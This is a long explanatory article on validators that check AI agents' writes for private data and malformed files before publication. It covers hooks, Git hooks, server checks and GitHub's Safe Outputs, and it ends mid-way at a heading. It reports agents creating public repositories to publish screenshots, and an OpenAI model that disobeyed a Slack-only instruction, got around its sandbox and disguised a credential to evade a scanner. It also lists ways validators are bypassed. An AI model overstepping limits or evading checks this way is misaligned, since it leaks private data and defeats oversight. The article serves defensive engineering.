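# Automated output validators for AI agents: checking writes for private data and broken file structure before they are published

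## What is an output validator for an AI agent?

An output validator is a program that inspects what an AI agent is about to write and then allows the write, blocks it, removes part of it or attaches a warning. Here, an agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running commands or posting comments. A write is any such action that creates or changes stored or published content, including uploading a file or submitting a web form. Validators matter most when an agent writes to a place that people outside the intended audience can read, such as a public code repository, a package registry or a web page. If the agent puts a customer's email address or a working password there, it has leaked it, and if it saves a damaged file, it may break the next program that reads it.

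### The agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its inputs. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the cycle. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and the list of tools. The model returns a structured request containing a tool's name and the values to pass to it, such as "write file" with a path and the full text of the file. The program carries out the operation and sends the result back to the model, which either requests another tool or finishes. Programmers call this cycle the agent loop, and a long task repeats it many times.

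The model "never runs anything on its own", in Anthropic's words. After it requests a write, the complete proposed write exists as data inside the program before anything outside changes. A validator checks the write at that point, but only if someone has added one. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, a tutorial for Amazon's own products, notes that without a check, the tool runs even if the values the model has chosen contain personal data. The tutorial adds a check using a hook, a point in the agent program where a user's own check runs before an action takes effect and can cancel the call.

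Developers can use this gap only when their own program runs the tool. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and those operations have usually finished before the developer's program can check them.

### An incident note

One example will serve throughout. An online shop has an agent that writes a short note after each outage and commits it to a public repository, which feeds the shop's status page. This is the agent's draft (example.com stands in for the shop's real domain):

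```
---
title: Outage: checkout unavailable
date: 2026-10-05
severity: high
---
Checkout failed from 09:10 to 09:52 because the payment
server at 10.20.30.40 ran out of disk space. We confirmed
the fix with card 4111 1111 1111 1111.
Questions to lena.hartwig@example.com.
```

The lines between the dashes are a header in YAML, a common notation for structured fields. In YAML, a colon followed by a space separates a field's name from its value. The title contains a second colon and space, so a program that parses the header stops with an error. Putting quotation marks around the title would fix the error.

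An ideal validator blocks the write because of the header and returns the parser's message with the line number, so that the agent can repair it. Lena Hartwig's email address is personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person, and the note loses nothing without it. The validator redacts it, perhaps by putting a team mailbox in its place. (If she were the shop's press contact, her address would belong on an allowlist, a list of values that the check lets through.)

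The server address is harder to judge. Addresses that begin with 10 belong to a range for private networks, so a stranger can't use it to reach the machine over the internet. But it does reveal something about how the shop numbers its network, and the validator can't tell from the text alone whether the shop minds, so the ideal validator warns about it. The ideal validator lets the card number through. A simple detector would flag the number because it has the length and check digit of a real card, but payment companies publish it for testing and it doesn't give access to anyone's account.

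All four items are in one file, so the block on the header keeps the whole note from being published. The agent receives the reasons, corrects the draft and submits it again. Real validators do only part of this.

### Verdicts and how to count them

The header check is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same verdict for the same input and rules, and it doesn't rely on a model's judgement. A search for text in the shape of an email address is also deterministic. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) define this kind of check precisely as a "gate", a function that takes the name of the tool, the values for it and the current state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject" with a reason. The gate reads the database without changing it and calls no model. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) uses "validator" for a deterministic script that verifies whether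 an agent's actions meet an organisation's standards, though its definition also includes scripts that run after the action.

To block is to refuse the write. To redact is to let it through without the offending part, and to warn is to let it through with a notice. For counting purposes all three are flags, and each flag or pass is either right or wrong:

| | The validator flags the write | The validator lets it pass |
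|---|---|---|
| The write contains a real violation | Catch (true positive): it flags Lena Hartwig's address | Miss (false negative): her address goes public |
| The write is harmless | False alarm (false positive): it flags the test card number | Correct pass (true negative): a clean note goes out |

These cells give three ratios. Recall, catches / (catches + misses), is the share of real violations that the check flags. Precision, catches / (catches + false alarms), is the share of flagged writes that are real violations. The false-positive rate, false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes), is the share of harmless writes that the check flags.

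*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) evaluates a validator that checks shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) rather than looking for leaks. Like a leak check, it runs before the output takes effect. It tests whether a command parses, whether the program it names exists, and whether that program's help text lists the options in the command. In a test on 7,944 invalid commands and 1,986 valid ones, it flagged 95.8% of the invalid commands (its recall) and 198 of the valid ones, a false-positive rate of 10.0%. Of all the commands it flagged, 97.5% were invalid (its precision).

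That last figure overstates how precise the check would be where violations are rarer, because four out of five commands in the test were bad by design. If only one write in a hundred were bad, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce about 96 catches and 990 false alarms in 10,000 writes, and precision would fall below 9%. A precision figure therefore means little without knowing how common violations were in the test.

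Averages over several checks can also mislead. When Reddy and colleagues audited their gates one by one, one gate was right in all 161 of its rejections, while another was right in only 5% of its rejections. Althoubi found that the check on options raised every false alarm, and the other two checks still caught half of all the errors.

### Instructions, reviewing models and sandboxes

The easiest way to keep email addresses out of public notes is to tell the agent not to publish any. Teams do this in the prompt or in instruction files that the agent reads at the start of each session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the guide to these files for the coding agent Claude Code, describes them as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook for blocking an action regardless of the model's decision.

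In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) put this difference on a scale, grading each constraint by how firmly the program enforces it. They studied the source code of 40 popular open-source agents, using AI models for the analysis and human reviewers to check it. A "prompt-only" constraint is a request to the model, and the program never checks that the model complied. With a "code-checked" constraint, the program tests the model's reply and rejects or repairs a bad value. With a "capability-bound" constraint, the agent lacks the means to break it. Of the constraints they found in the request to the model, 67% were prompt-only.

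By their account, a constraint stated only in the prompt fails whenever the model errs, while one checked in code fails only if the check has a bug. This slightly overstates the reliability of code checks for leak detection, because a check can run exactly as its author intended and still miss an unfamiliar kind of access token.

A model can break a rule that it has only been told to follow. Reddy and colleagues tested this with a simulated airline help desk, where the rules on cancellations and baggage were in a document for the model to follow, but the tools carried out any well-formed request. With GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures they observed were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error. Adding four gates in front of the tools raised the share of tasks that ended correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%. The larger GPT-5.2 also triggered the gates in 43 of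 250 runs. Neither model is current, so these rates may not apply to newer ones. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports that safeguards in the prompt brought only "limited gains" against leaks, in tests without any attacker.

Having a check does not guarantee that the check is good. Weng and colleagues found checks both before and after the model call at 82% of the places where these programs call a model, but only 5.3% of those places met every constraint the researchers thought the job required. One coding agent, Codewhale, looked for code in the model's reply and ran it without checking that anyone had approved running it.

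Another option is to have a second model review each write, since it can weigh meaning in a way that a fixed rule cannot. However, *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) points out that model-based checks, like human review, add a variable decision where static rules can give a fixed one. The reviewer may approve a note that it blocked the day before, and each review requires another model call.

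A sandbox limits what the agent's actions can reach, such as which folders it may change and which machines it may contact. *AgentTrust* (2026) treats sandboxes as necessary but separate from a layer that gives a verdict on each action, and the incident note shows why. The agent has to publish the note, so the sandbox must allow access to the public repository. That access also lets Lena Hartwig's address through with the rest of the text, so something else has to check the note for private data.

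### Why check before publication

A team could also let the agent publish freely and scan the results afterwards. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for recording what agents do, assigns checks after execution a role in debugging, audit and recovery. Recovery often works well enough inside a private workspace, where someone can undo a bad edit, but a leak is much harder to undo once it has been published.

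Say the note went out with the email address in it and a colleague noticed an hour later. Deleting the line in a new commit does not help much, because Git, the version-control system behind the repository, keeps the earlier version in its history. Deleting the entire repository will not fix the problem either, as The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* warns. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* lists where the data may survive:

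- in clones, the copies on other people's machines, and in forks, the copies under other accounts
- in cached pages that anyone with the commit's identifier can open
- in pull requests (proposals to merge a change) that refer to the commit

The team can rewrite the history with a special tool and ask the site's operators to purge the cached pages, but it cannot remove the address from other people's clones. If a colleague later updates an old clone and pushes from it, the address returns to the shared repository. Rewriting can also make the leak easier to find, because it changes the identifiers of the affected commits. Someone with an older copy can see where the two histories diverge and find exactly what the team removed.

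If a secret (a credential such as a password, token or private key) leaks, GitHub advises revoking or replacing it before doing anything else. Once the secret no longer grants access, rewriting the history may not be worth the trouble. This remedy doesn't work for personal data, because although Lena Hartwig might get a new mailbox, nobody can revoke a home address or a diagnosis.

Scanning afterwards also relies on somebody noticing the leak. A leak is usually a silent failure, an action that takes effect wrongly and raises no error. The commit succeeds and the agent reports that it has finished. Althoubi argues on this ground for refusing doubtful actions in advance, since a wrong refusal leads to a retry and a silent error may do far more harm. The argument seems right for publication, though Reddy and colleagues caution that an agent may fail to recover from a block and leave its task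 undone.

### An agent that errs

All of this assumes, as Althoubi does, "a buggy or hallucinating agent, not a malicious one". A malicious agent could get past the check by putting the data into a form that no rule matches, and Althoubi leaves that case to sandboxes.

Agents can disclose private data by mistake, and this alone is a large problem. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent program on 936 office tasks, such as sending a hiring manager an update on a candidate. No task asked for or needed private data, but the best combination (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) still disclosed some to a person who should not have had it in 32.5% of tasks, and the worst (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent kit) did so in 94.4%. These rates do not represent everyday use, because the researchers worded the tasks to encourage oversharing and kept only those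 on which a trial agent had already leaked private data.

The 12 agents leaked an average of 17.1% of the protected card details and 84.7% of the personal preferences. A validator can search for card numbers by their fixed format, which personal preferences lack.

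## What have agents published by mistake?

Guo and colleagues worded their office tasks to encourage oversharing, but agents have also published private material during ordinary work. In the documented cases, private content ended up in a public file, an agent sent content to the wrong place, or a release included an agent's working files. A text check, which searches the words of a write for known patterns, could have detected only some of these mistakes. Most of the counts come from security companies, which sell products to people worried about such leaks. None of the cases required an attacker, unlike *GitLost* (2026), in which researchers used a public message to trick an agent into posting private code.

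### Private content copied into public files

A program usually needs a key, a string of characters that works like a password, to use an online service. The safe way to supply the key is to store it outside the source code and have the program fetch it when it runs. Pasting the key into the code is quicker, and the program works just as well, but anyone who can read the code can then use the key. Programmers call this hardcoding a secret, and they were doing it long before AI agents existed.

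GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in the 1.94 billion public commits made on GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian, which sells software that finds such secrets, reports that 3.2% of commits co-written with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The Claude Code commits made up 0.4% of all public commits and 0.9% of the leaks.

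GitGuardian identified these commits by a line in the commit's description that credits Claude as a co-author. The line shows that Claude Code helped with the commit, but not whether the agent or the developer added the key. Commits made with an agent but without the credit count towards the baseline.

The gap doesn't show that Claude Code causes leaks, because the commits differ in more than the tool:

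- **The developers differ.** GitGuardian reports that 54% of the developers active on GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. If newcomers rely on agents more than experienced programmers do, inexperience may explain part of the gap.
- **The projects may differ.** Someone who is connecting an app to five online services handles more keys than someone who is correcting a manual, and may also be more likely to use an agent.
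- **The commits differ in size.** From April onward, commits with Claude Code had about twice as many lines on average. Twice as much code offers roughly twice as many places for a key, so the leak rate per line may have been about the same.

The rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, roughly the human rate. GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September and suggests that either the model or the way people used it had improved. However, the rate seems to have started falling before the release, and the difference in commit size had also disappeared by the end of the year. The users must have changed too, since the number of these commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

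GitGuardian reports a yearly average of 3.2% but a worst month of 3.1%. An average can't be higher than its highest month, so GitGuardian either counted the two differently or made an error in one of them. Commits with Claude Code seem to have leaked more often for part of 2025, but it is less certain that they leaked "twice as often". A better test would follow the same developers on the same projects, with and without an agent. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", since developers still decide what to accept and publish.

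GitGuardian's scanner found every secret in this count by reading text, so a text check could have found them too. A plain list of patterns would find fewer, because GitGuardian also uses machine learning to judge strings that have no fixed format. For its less reliable detectors, it counts a secret only if the secret was valid when it first appeared. The count also leaves out any secrets that the scanner failed to recognise and any that GitHub's own filter, Push Protection, had already stopped.

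### Content sent to the wrong place

An agent can also publish something that contains no secret and would have been fine in a private channel. Glow's report *PixelLeak* (29 September 2026) describes the largest documented case. Coding agents working for developers at more than 300 organisations (343, according to TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies*) had put more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, across more than 900 repositories.

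The agents were trying to help reviewers, who usually want to see before-and-after screenshots when a developer changes how a program looks. A person can attach these to a pull request in the browser, and GitHub applies the right access restrictions. Agents mostly work from the command line, and GitHub's command-line tool had no way to attach an image. Screenshots saved in the private repository would not display in the pull request, because GitHub's image service fetches pictures without logging in. A public repository got around both problems, so the agents created one and linked to the images there.

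Glow reproduced this in its laboratory with a version of the game Minesweeper in a private repository. The researchers asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, to change the colour of the header and show them the result. The agent wrote in its reasoning that reviewers had to see its two screenshots, but that the repository was supposed to contain only the game's single file. It concluded that it had to store the screenshots elsewhere and created a public repository for them. Glow considers this reasoning representative of many of the real cases.

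The test explains well how an agent ends up using a public repository. It is weaker evidence of whether an agent would publish sensitive images, because the test used two harmless pictures of Minesweeper. In at least one real case, an agent published sensitive screenshots after a developer at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees asked it to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The screenshots showed a utility company's billing records and were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

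The workaround also spread. At one software vendor, agents began publishing screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can reuse. They then uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings, as well as summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. At about a third of the affected organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. In several large organisations, the agent had found the tool by itself.

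In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under the employee's own username, so a company that scans only its own GitHub account would not find them. Some images were attached to releases, so they don't appear in a repository's ordinary list of files.

Glow sells endpoint security, software that protects employees' computers, and a leak that starts on a laptop and bypasses the company's GitHub account gives companies a good reason to buy it. *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), from the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, reports that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images, or said whether outsiders downloaded any. Others therefore can't easily check the totals, although the explanation of why agents did this is convincing. GitHub has since removed much of the reason for the workaround. On 1 September, according to Mynavi News, it added an option for attaching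 files to its command-line tool, but the option doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines.

A text check would have found nothing in a screenshot of a billing record because, as Glow says of scanners, "they read text, not pixels". But an agent has to create a new public repository before it can upload to it, and the request to create it states in text that it will be public. A check on the destination could have stopped the agent at that point without having to understand the images.

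In the PixelLeak cases, nobody seems to have told the agents where the screenshots were allowed to go. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that did have such an instruction. OpenAI was testing an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The internal model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the small model.

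OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. A sandbox was supposed to block outside access, but the model found a way around it after about an hour. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other entrants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure seems to have done little harm beyond giving away a research result.

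Here too, a text check on the content would have let the write through. A description of a training method contains no password or personal data, and the same words were acceptable in Slack. A list of permitted destinations would have caught the violation, but only if the model couldn't bypass the check. That condition matters here because OpenAI reports that, in another task, the model disguised a credential after a scanner had blocked it. An output validator designed to catch agents' mistakes isn't designed to stop an agent from evading it. OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging each action separately, and then restored limited access.

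Agents can also send content to the wrong place without writing anything. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an incident that the security company NordLayer says it uncovered. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some proposed changes, and the project's instructions directed the assistant to a settings file for one access token. The file also held production passwords and a credential for the personnel system. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service.

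The passwords left the company, although nothing became public as far as the account shows. A text check might have recognised some of them, but only if it inspected what the assistant read and passed on to the service. A check that inspects only file edits, commits and uploads would have missed them.

### Working files swept into a release

Agents keep their own files, such as settings, notes and records of past sessions. These can be harmless on a developer's machine but cause a leak if someone publishes the folder that contains them.

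Claude Code stores one such file, its settings file, in the project folder. Before running a new kind of command, it asks the developer for permission. If the developer chooses "allow always", Claude Code saves the exact command in the file, including any password in it, so that it doesn't have to ask again. JavaScript developers often publish their projects on npm, a public registry of code packages. npm builds each package from the contents of the project folder and leaves out files that the developer has excluded, but it doesn't exclude Claude Code's folder by default or warn the developer about it.

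Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* sets out how often this happened. Lakera is a cybersecurity firm, so it has a commercial interest in such findings as well, but it explains its method more fully than Glow does. Its researchers wrote a program that followed npm's public feed of changes, downloaded every new or updated package and looked inside for the settings file. These are the results, which became public in April 2026:

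| | Number |
|---|---|
| Packages that the program examined | about 46,500 |
| Packages that contained the settings file | 428 |
| Settings files that contained credentials | 33 (in 30 packages) |

About one in 13 of the published settings files contained a credential, but only about one in 1,550 of all the packages did. The overall rate may be low because many of the developers don't use Claude Code or excluded the folder.

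Some of the credentials were serious. Lakera found npm publishing tokens, which a stranger could use to release a harmful new version of someone else's package. It also found GitHub access tokens, and a username, password and email address in a single saved command. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) calls all of the credentials "live", but Lakera says only that the files contained credentials, and some were passwords for local test accounts. As on GitHub, the developer has to replace every leaked credential, because deprecating a version stops npm from installing it by default but leaves the package file available.

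The problem extends beyond npm. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security firm Apiiro found the same settings file in public GitHub repositories. Other agent tools have similar weak points. GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in public workspaces of the personal assistant OpenClaw. It also found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Developers may have put many of these secrets there themselves, following popular setup guides.

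In the npm cases, a text check on the agent's own edits would have come at the wrong time. Claude Code itself saves the settings file when the developer approves a command, and the file is still private then. A check could have detected the password in the proposed command, but blocking all such commands would interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

Checking the finished package just before publication would have been more useful. A text check could recognise tokens with a known format, although it might miss an ordinary password inside a command. A rule about file names would be simpler and more reliable here. TechTalks recommends that companies refuse to build any package that contains an agent's settings folder, which would have stopped all 428 packages, whether or not a scanner could recognise the credentials inside.

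## Where must the check stand so that every write passes it?

A rule against publishing an agent's settings folder helps only if every package goes through the program that applies the rule. Security engineers faced the same problem when many users began to share one computer and any program might try to read or change someone else's files. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the idea of a reference monitor, a part of the system that decides whether each such attempt may go ahead. It has to meet three requirements:

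- The system always invokes it, so no attempt can go around it.
- It is tamperproof, so the programs it controls can't change it or turn it off.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The program that an output validator controls is the agent. A coding agent usually has a shell, which lets it do almost everything its user can. It can publish by a route nobody thought of, as the PixelLeak agents did, or edit the validator's files.

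When a check crashes, it either fails open, letting the write through, or fails closed, blocking it. Failing closed is usually better for a public location because leaked data can't be taken back. For a private draft, blocking the write may do more harm than letting it through unchecked.

### A hook before the tool call

In Claude Code, the hook for this position is PreToolUse. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, it receives the tool's name and input, and it can deny the call and give the model a reason. If the agent writes the incident note with its file tool, the input contains the path and the whole draft, so a validator can block the write before Lena Hartwig's address reaches the disk.

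Other tools don't give the hook the full text it needs to check. When the agent changes one line of an existing file, the hook receives only the old and new text of that passage, so it has to reconstruct the file before it can check whether the header still parses. When the agent runs `git push`, the hook receives the command but not the text that the command publishes.

A hook also runs only for the tools that its settings name. A hook for the "Edit" and "Write" tools doesn't run when the agent creates the same file with a shell command, because that goes through a tool called Bash. Claude Code can also start shell commands through a tool called Monitor, and hooks for Bash have covered those only since version 2.1.314. Tools from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server have longer names. To cover every tool of a server called "memory", a hook needs the setting `mcp__memory__.*`, because `mcp__memory`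 matches none of them. For a leak check, the safest setting is to name no tools, which makes the hook run on practically every call.

A developer can narrow a hook further, for example to shell commands that start with `git`. Anthropic calls this filter "best-effort" and recommends Claude Code's permission rules for a firm ban. But those rules match tools, commands and paths, so they can't detect an email address in a draft.

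The location of a hook's settings determines who can turn it off. Anyone who can edit a project's settings file can remove the hook, and that may include the agent. A company's administrators can instead put hooks in managed settings, where a developer's option to disable all hooks doesn't affect them. Hooks in a developer's personal settings don't run in Claude Code's cloud sessions, because those sessions don't read that file.

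By default, a hook that crashes usually fails open, meaning that the call goes ahead. The result of a command hook depends on its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Code 2 blocks the call, while Anthropic treats codes other than 0 and 2 as non-blocking errors. *Claude Code Hooks Explained* (Crosley, 2026) calls this "the single biggest hook footgun", because programs conventionally return 1 when they fail. A Python validator that crashes on an odd character in the incident note would therefore return 1 and let the note through. Since version 2.1.295, developers can change this default by setting the `onFailure` field to "block".

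Apache Magpie's *agent-guard* is an elaborate check in this position. Magpie is a set of agent tools for people who maintain open-source projects, and its guard checks shell commands in ten different agent programs. One of its rules refuses a comment on a pull request that would notify anyone except the person who opened it. To apply this rule, the guard must work out what a shell command will do, and shells offer many ways to write the same command. The guard looks inside commands that start other commands, recognises `g'i't` as `git`, and refuses a line that mentions Git if it can't parse the quotation marks. All this makes the guard complex, although people should be able to verify it completely. It still doesn't see what a script does if the agent writes the script to a file and runs it later.

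A maintainer can override one of Apache Magpie's rules by putting a visible setting in front of the command. This makes the exception easy to spot in a log, but the agent writes the commands, so it could add the setting too. The switch that turns off every rule is better protected, because the guard accepts it only from whoever started the agent program. Magpie also warns that an agent can edit a copy of the guard stored inside the project, and recommends installing the guard where the agent can't write.

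Agent programs differ in what they do when the guard breaks. In OpenAI's Codex, errors and timeouts in the guard don't block anything. In Grok Build, a missing guard script did block the command, apparently because Python exits with code 2 when it can't find a script. Magpie's design leans towards letting commands through when the guard fails, so that a fault doesn't stop people from working. A broken installation can then look like a working one, so Magpie's documentation recommends trying a forbidden command after setup.

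Some hooks are deliberately much narrower. NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys* (2026) describes a scanner in its NemoClaw software that checks only writes to the agent's memory and workspace files, comparing them with 14 secret patterns. This helps keep passwords out of notes that the agent will reread, but it doesn't check what the agent publishes.

### A hook on the commit

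Git has its own hooks, including pre-commit, which runs a script just before Git records a commit. The script can examine the complete files to be committed, whether the agent changed them with an editing tool or a shell command. A validator run by this hook can parse the incident note's whole header and report the second colon.

This hook checks only commits made with Git on that machine. It doesn't run if the agent posts the note as a comment or creates the file through GitHub's API. It may also miss npm packages, which can include files that Git has never recorded.

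The hook is easy to bypass. An agent or a person can skip it by adding `--no-verify` to the commit command. Git doesn't copy hooks when someone clones a repository, so each machine needs its own installation. A single setting can also point Git to a different folder of hooks. Magpie uses its tool-call guard to protect its Git hooks from this kind of accident. Lefthook is a tool for managing Git hooks, and the guard refuses certain forms of `lefthook install` that would overwrite or disconnect them.

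If the pre-commit script crashes, Git normally cancels the commit, because it treats any exit code other than 0 as a refusal. But if the script is missing, Git makes the commit anyway.

### A check on the receiving server

A Git server can run a similar script, called a pre-receive hook, before it accepts a push. The hook checks every push to that server, even if someone skipped the local hooks. It can examine each new commit in the push, so it can find a password that one commit added and the next removed. An agent that can push can't edit the script unless it also has administrative access to the server. If the script crashes, the server normally rejects the push, just as a crash in the pre-commit hook normally blocks the commit.

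GitHub lets customers install such scripts only on the self-hosted GitHub Enterprise Server. On its public site it offers push protection, the filter that had already removed some secrets from GitGuardian's count. Push protection searches incoming commits for known credential formats and refuses the push if it finds one. Its built-in patterns are for secrets, so it would let Lena Hartwig's address through. By default, anyone allowed to push can bypass a refusal by giving a reason, and an agent working under a developer's account may be able to do the same. The provider of any hosted scanner decides what happens when a scan fails or takes too long, so a team should check this before relying on the scanner.

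A company's own server can check only what arrives there, and in most of the PixelLeak cases the images went to employees' personal accounts instead. The gaps of these three positions partly overlap:

| What the agent does with the incident note | Hook on the file-editing tools | Git pre-commit hook | Hook on the company's Git server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the file, commits and pushes | Checks it | Checks it | Checks it |
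| Writes the file with a shell command, commits and pushes | Misses it | Checks it | Checks it |
| Edits the file, commits with `--no-verify` and pushes | Checks it | Misses it | Checks it |
| Edits the file, commits and pushes to a personal account elsewhere | Checks it | Checks it | Misses it |
| Posts the text as a comment with a shell command | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

A team can add hooks to close these gaps, but each new tool may open another. Moving the permission to publish from the agent to a separate process is more reliable.

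### A separate process that publishes

GitHub has built this arrangement into Agentic Workflows, its system for running AI agents on its automated job service, GitHub Actions. The part that handles writes is called Safe Outputs. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the system's designers assume an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, so they "stage and vet all writes".

Suppose the shop publishes its incident notes as GitHub issues, which are numbered posts on a repository's public discussion list. The process has four steps:

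1. A person lists the permitted operations in the workflow's settings, such as creating up to three issues.
2. The agent runs with read-only access to GitHub. To publish the note, it calls a tool named `create_issue` with a title and a body. A small server, the gateway, checks the form of the request and adds it to a file, one request per line. No issue exists yet.
3. When the agent has finished, the workflow hands the file to a separate job. This job has permission to create issues, and the agent can't reach its credentials.
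4. The job checks each request again and publishes what passes.

The job repeats the gateway's checks because the gateway runs in the same environment as the agent, and the agent might change the file. GitHub's user guide, *Safe Outputs*, adds that the reply to the agent confirms only that the gateway has recorded the request. The job may still refuse it. The gateway can catch simple mistakes earlier, such as a comment with too many links, and tell the agent how to correct them.

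GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, sets the order of the job's checks. The job first compares the request with a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields it must have. It then counts the requests, cleans the text, filters the links, checks the target repository and resolves references to issues that don't exist yet. The job may contact GitHub to publish only after a request has passed all of these steps.

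If the limit is three issues and the agent requests four, the job rejects all four. But the limit applies to each run separately, so two runs at the same time can create six issues between them.

The target check passes only if the repository's name exactly matches an entry in an allowlist. GitHub contradicts itself about what happens without a list. In one passage, the job must reject any other repository, while another describes the default, an empty list, as "no cross-repository restrictions". Anyone who relies on this check should write out the list and test it.

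#### Cleaning the text

GitHub calls the cleaning of text sanitisation, and the specification puts it in this order:

1. Convert the characters to a standard form and remove invisible ones.
2. Remove links that use anything other than `http`, `https` or `mailto`.
3. If the workflow has a list of permitted domains, redact links to all others.
4. Disarm a command at the start of the text, such as `/close`, so that it doesn't trigger an action.
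5. Put a space after the @ in a mention such as `@user`, unless the workflow permits it, so that GitHub doesn't notify that person.
6. Remove hidden comments, close any unfinished code block and turn unsafe tags into plain text.
7. Cut the text off at 524,288 characters.

A later passage gives a different sequence, also "in order": removing null bytes (characters that can make a program stop reading early), checking links, then images, then HTML tags, and finally leaving code alone. The specification doesn't explain how the two lists fit together.

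The job redacts links to domains that are not on the domain list. If the list contains `github.com` and `*.github.io`, the job keeps a link to `docs.github.io` but replaces a link to `malicious.example.com` with a notice and logs the original. The asterisk covers only subdomains, so `github.io` itself needs its own entry. The list is empty by default, in which case the job filters no domains.

Neither sequence would help much with the incident note. Both mainly defend against harmful links, commands and markup, and neither has a step for personal data or network addresses. Read literally, the rule for mentions would turn Lena Hartwig's address into `lena.hartwig@ example.com`, which anyone can still read. The schema wouldn't catch the faulty header either, because it only requires an issue's body to be text.

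The specification covers credentials more fully, but with few details. GitHub shows "remove secrets" as the last of three analyses, after filtering the operations and moderating the content. The specification also mentions a search for strings that look like credentials, but it doesn't list the patterns, and neither sanitisation sequence includes the search. It rates this search "Medium (novel formats evade)". It rates the masking of secrets already registered with GitHub Actions "high", since the program has the exact strings to look for. These ratings are GitHub's own judgement, and the specification includes no measurements to support them. The search matters less here than it would elsewhere, because GitHub tries to keep secrets out of the agent's reach.

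The exemption for code could weaken all of this. The later passage says that the job must not sanitise code blocks or inline code. This is reasonable, because adding a space after an @ can break a program that someone wants to copy. But agents tend to put log excerpts in code blocks, and logs often contain addresses and tokens. If the search for credentials follows the same exemption, it skips the part of the note where a credential is most likely to be. The first sequence is narrower and exempts code only from the rules on commands and mentions. GitHub now refers to a workflow setting that allows links in code, which suggests that the exemption is no longer automatic for links.

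#### Rejecting a request and skipping a line

The specification states as a principle that invalid input leads to rejection, "not degraded execution". It also says that if some lines of the request file are damaged, the job must skip them with a warning and process the valid ones.

The two rules agree about any single request, because the job never publishes a damaged line. They differ when requests belong together. For example, the agent might ask to correct the time of the outage in an existing issue and to add a comment announcing the correction. If the line with the correction is damaged, the comment still goes out and announces a correction that was never made. The rule on counts instead rejects the whole group, on the grounds that partial execution may leave things inconsistent. With a limit of three, the rules together reject four valid requests but, oddly, seem to let three through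 if the fourth is damaged. In the specification's sample code, which doesn't catch parsing errors, one damaged line would stop the job.

Skipping is acceptable for preventing leaks, because nothing goes out unchecked. For related requests, the user guide describes a better option, in which the agent can mark the comment as dependent on the correction. The job then publishes the comment only if the correction has succeeded, and doesn't publish it if the dependency is missing or circular. But the job can't undo anything it has already published.

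#### How well the arrangement meets the requirements

Safe Outputs comes closest to meeting the requirement that the check always run. The agent can't create a public repository as the PixelLeak agents did, because it has no write access and the listed operations don't include creating one. If the publishing job crashes before it publishes, nothing is published, because the agent can't publish directly. The guarantee covers only GitHub and the other services the workflow connects in this way. The agent may still be able to send data to any website its firewall allows, and that traffic doesn't pass through the publishing job.

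People can still weaken the checks by changing the workflow's settings. The system compares a fingerprint of the settings before each run to detect changes made after it prepared the workflow. It can't detect a bad change that the workflow's owners have accepted into the source files, so GitHub recommends code review for those files.

The job is easier to verify than Magpie's guard because each request arrives as labelled fields, so it doesn't have to interpret shell commands. But Safe Outputs now supports dozens of operations, including some for Jira and other outside services, and the specification recommends a full conformance test suite without providing one. A team that only needs to publish incident notes could write a much smaller version, with one operation and one destination.

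Changing where the check stands also doesn't improve its rules. A request passes if it names a permitted repository and contains no suspicious string, even when its text comes from private code, as in the GitLost attack.

### Choosing rules by audience

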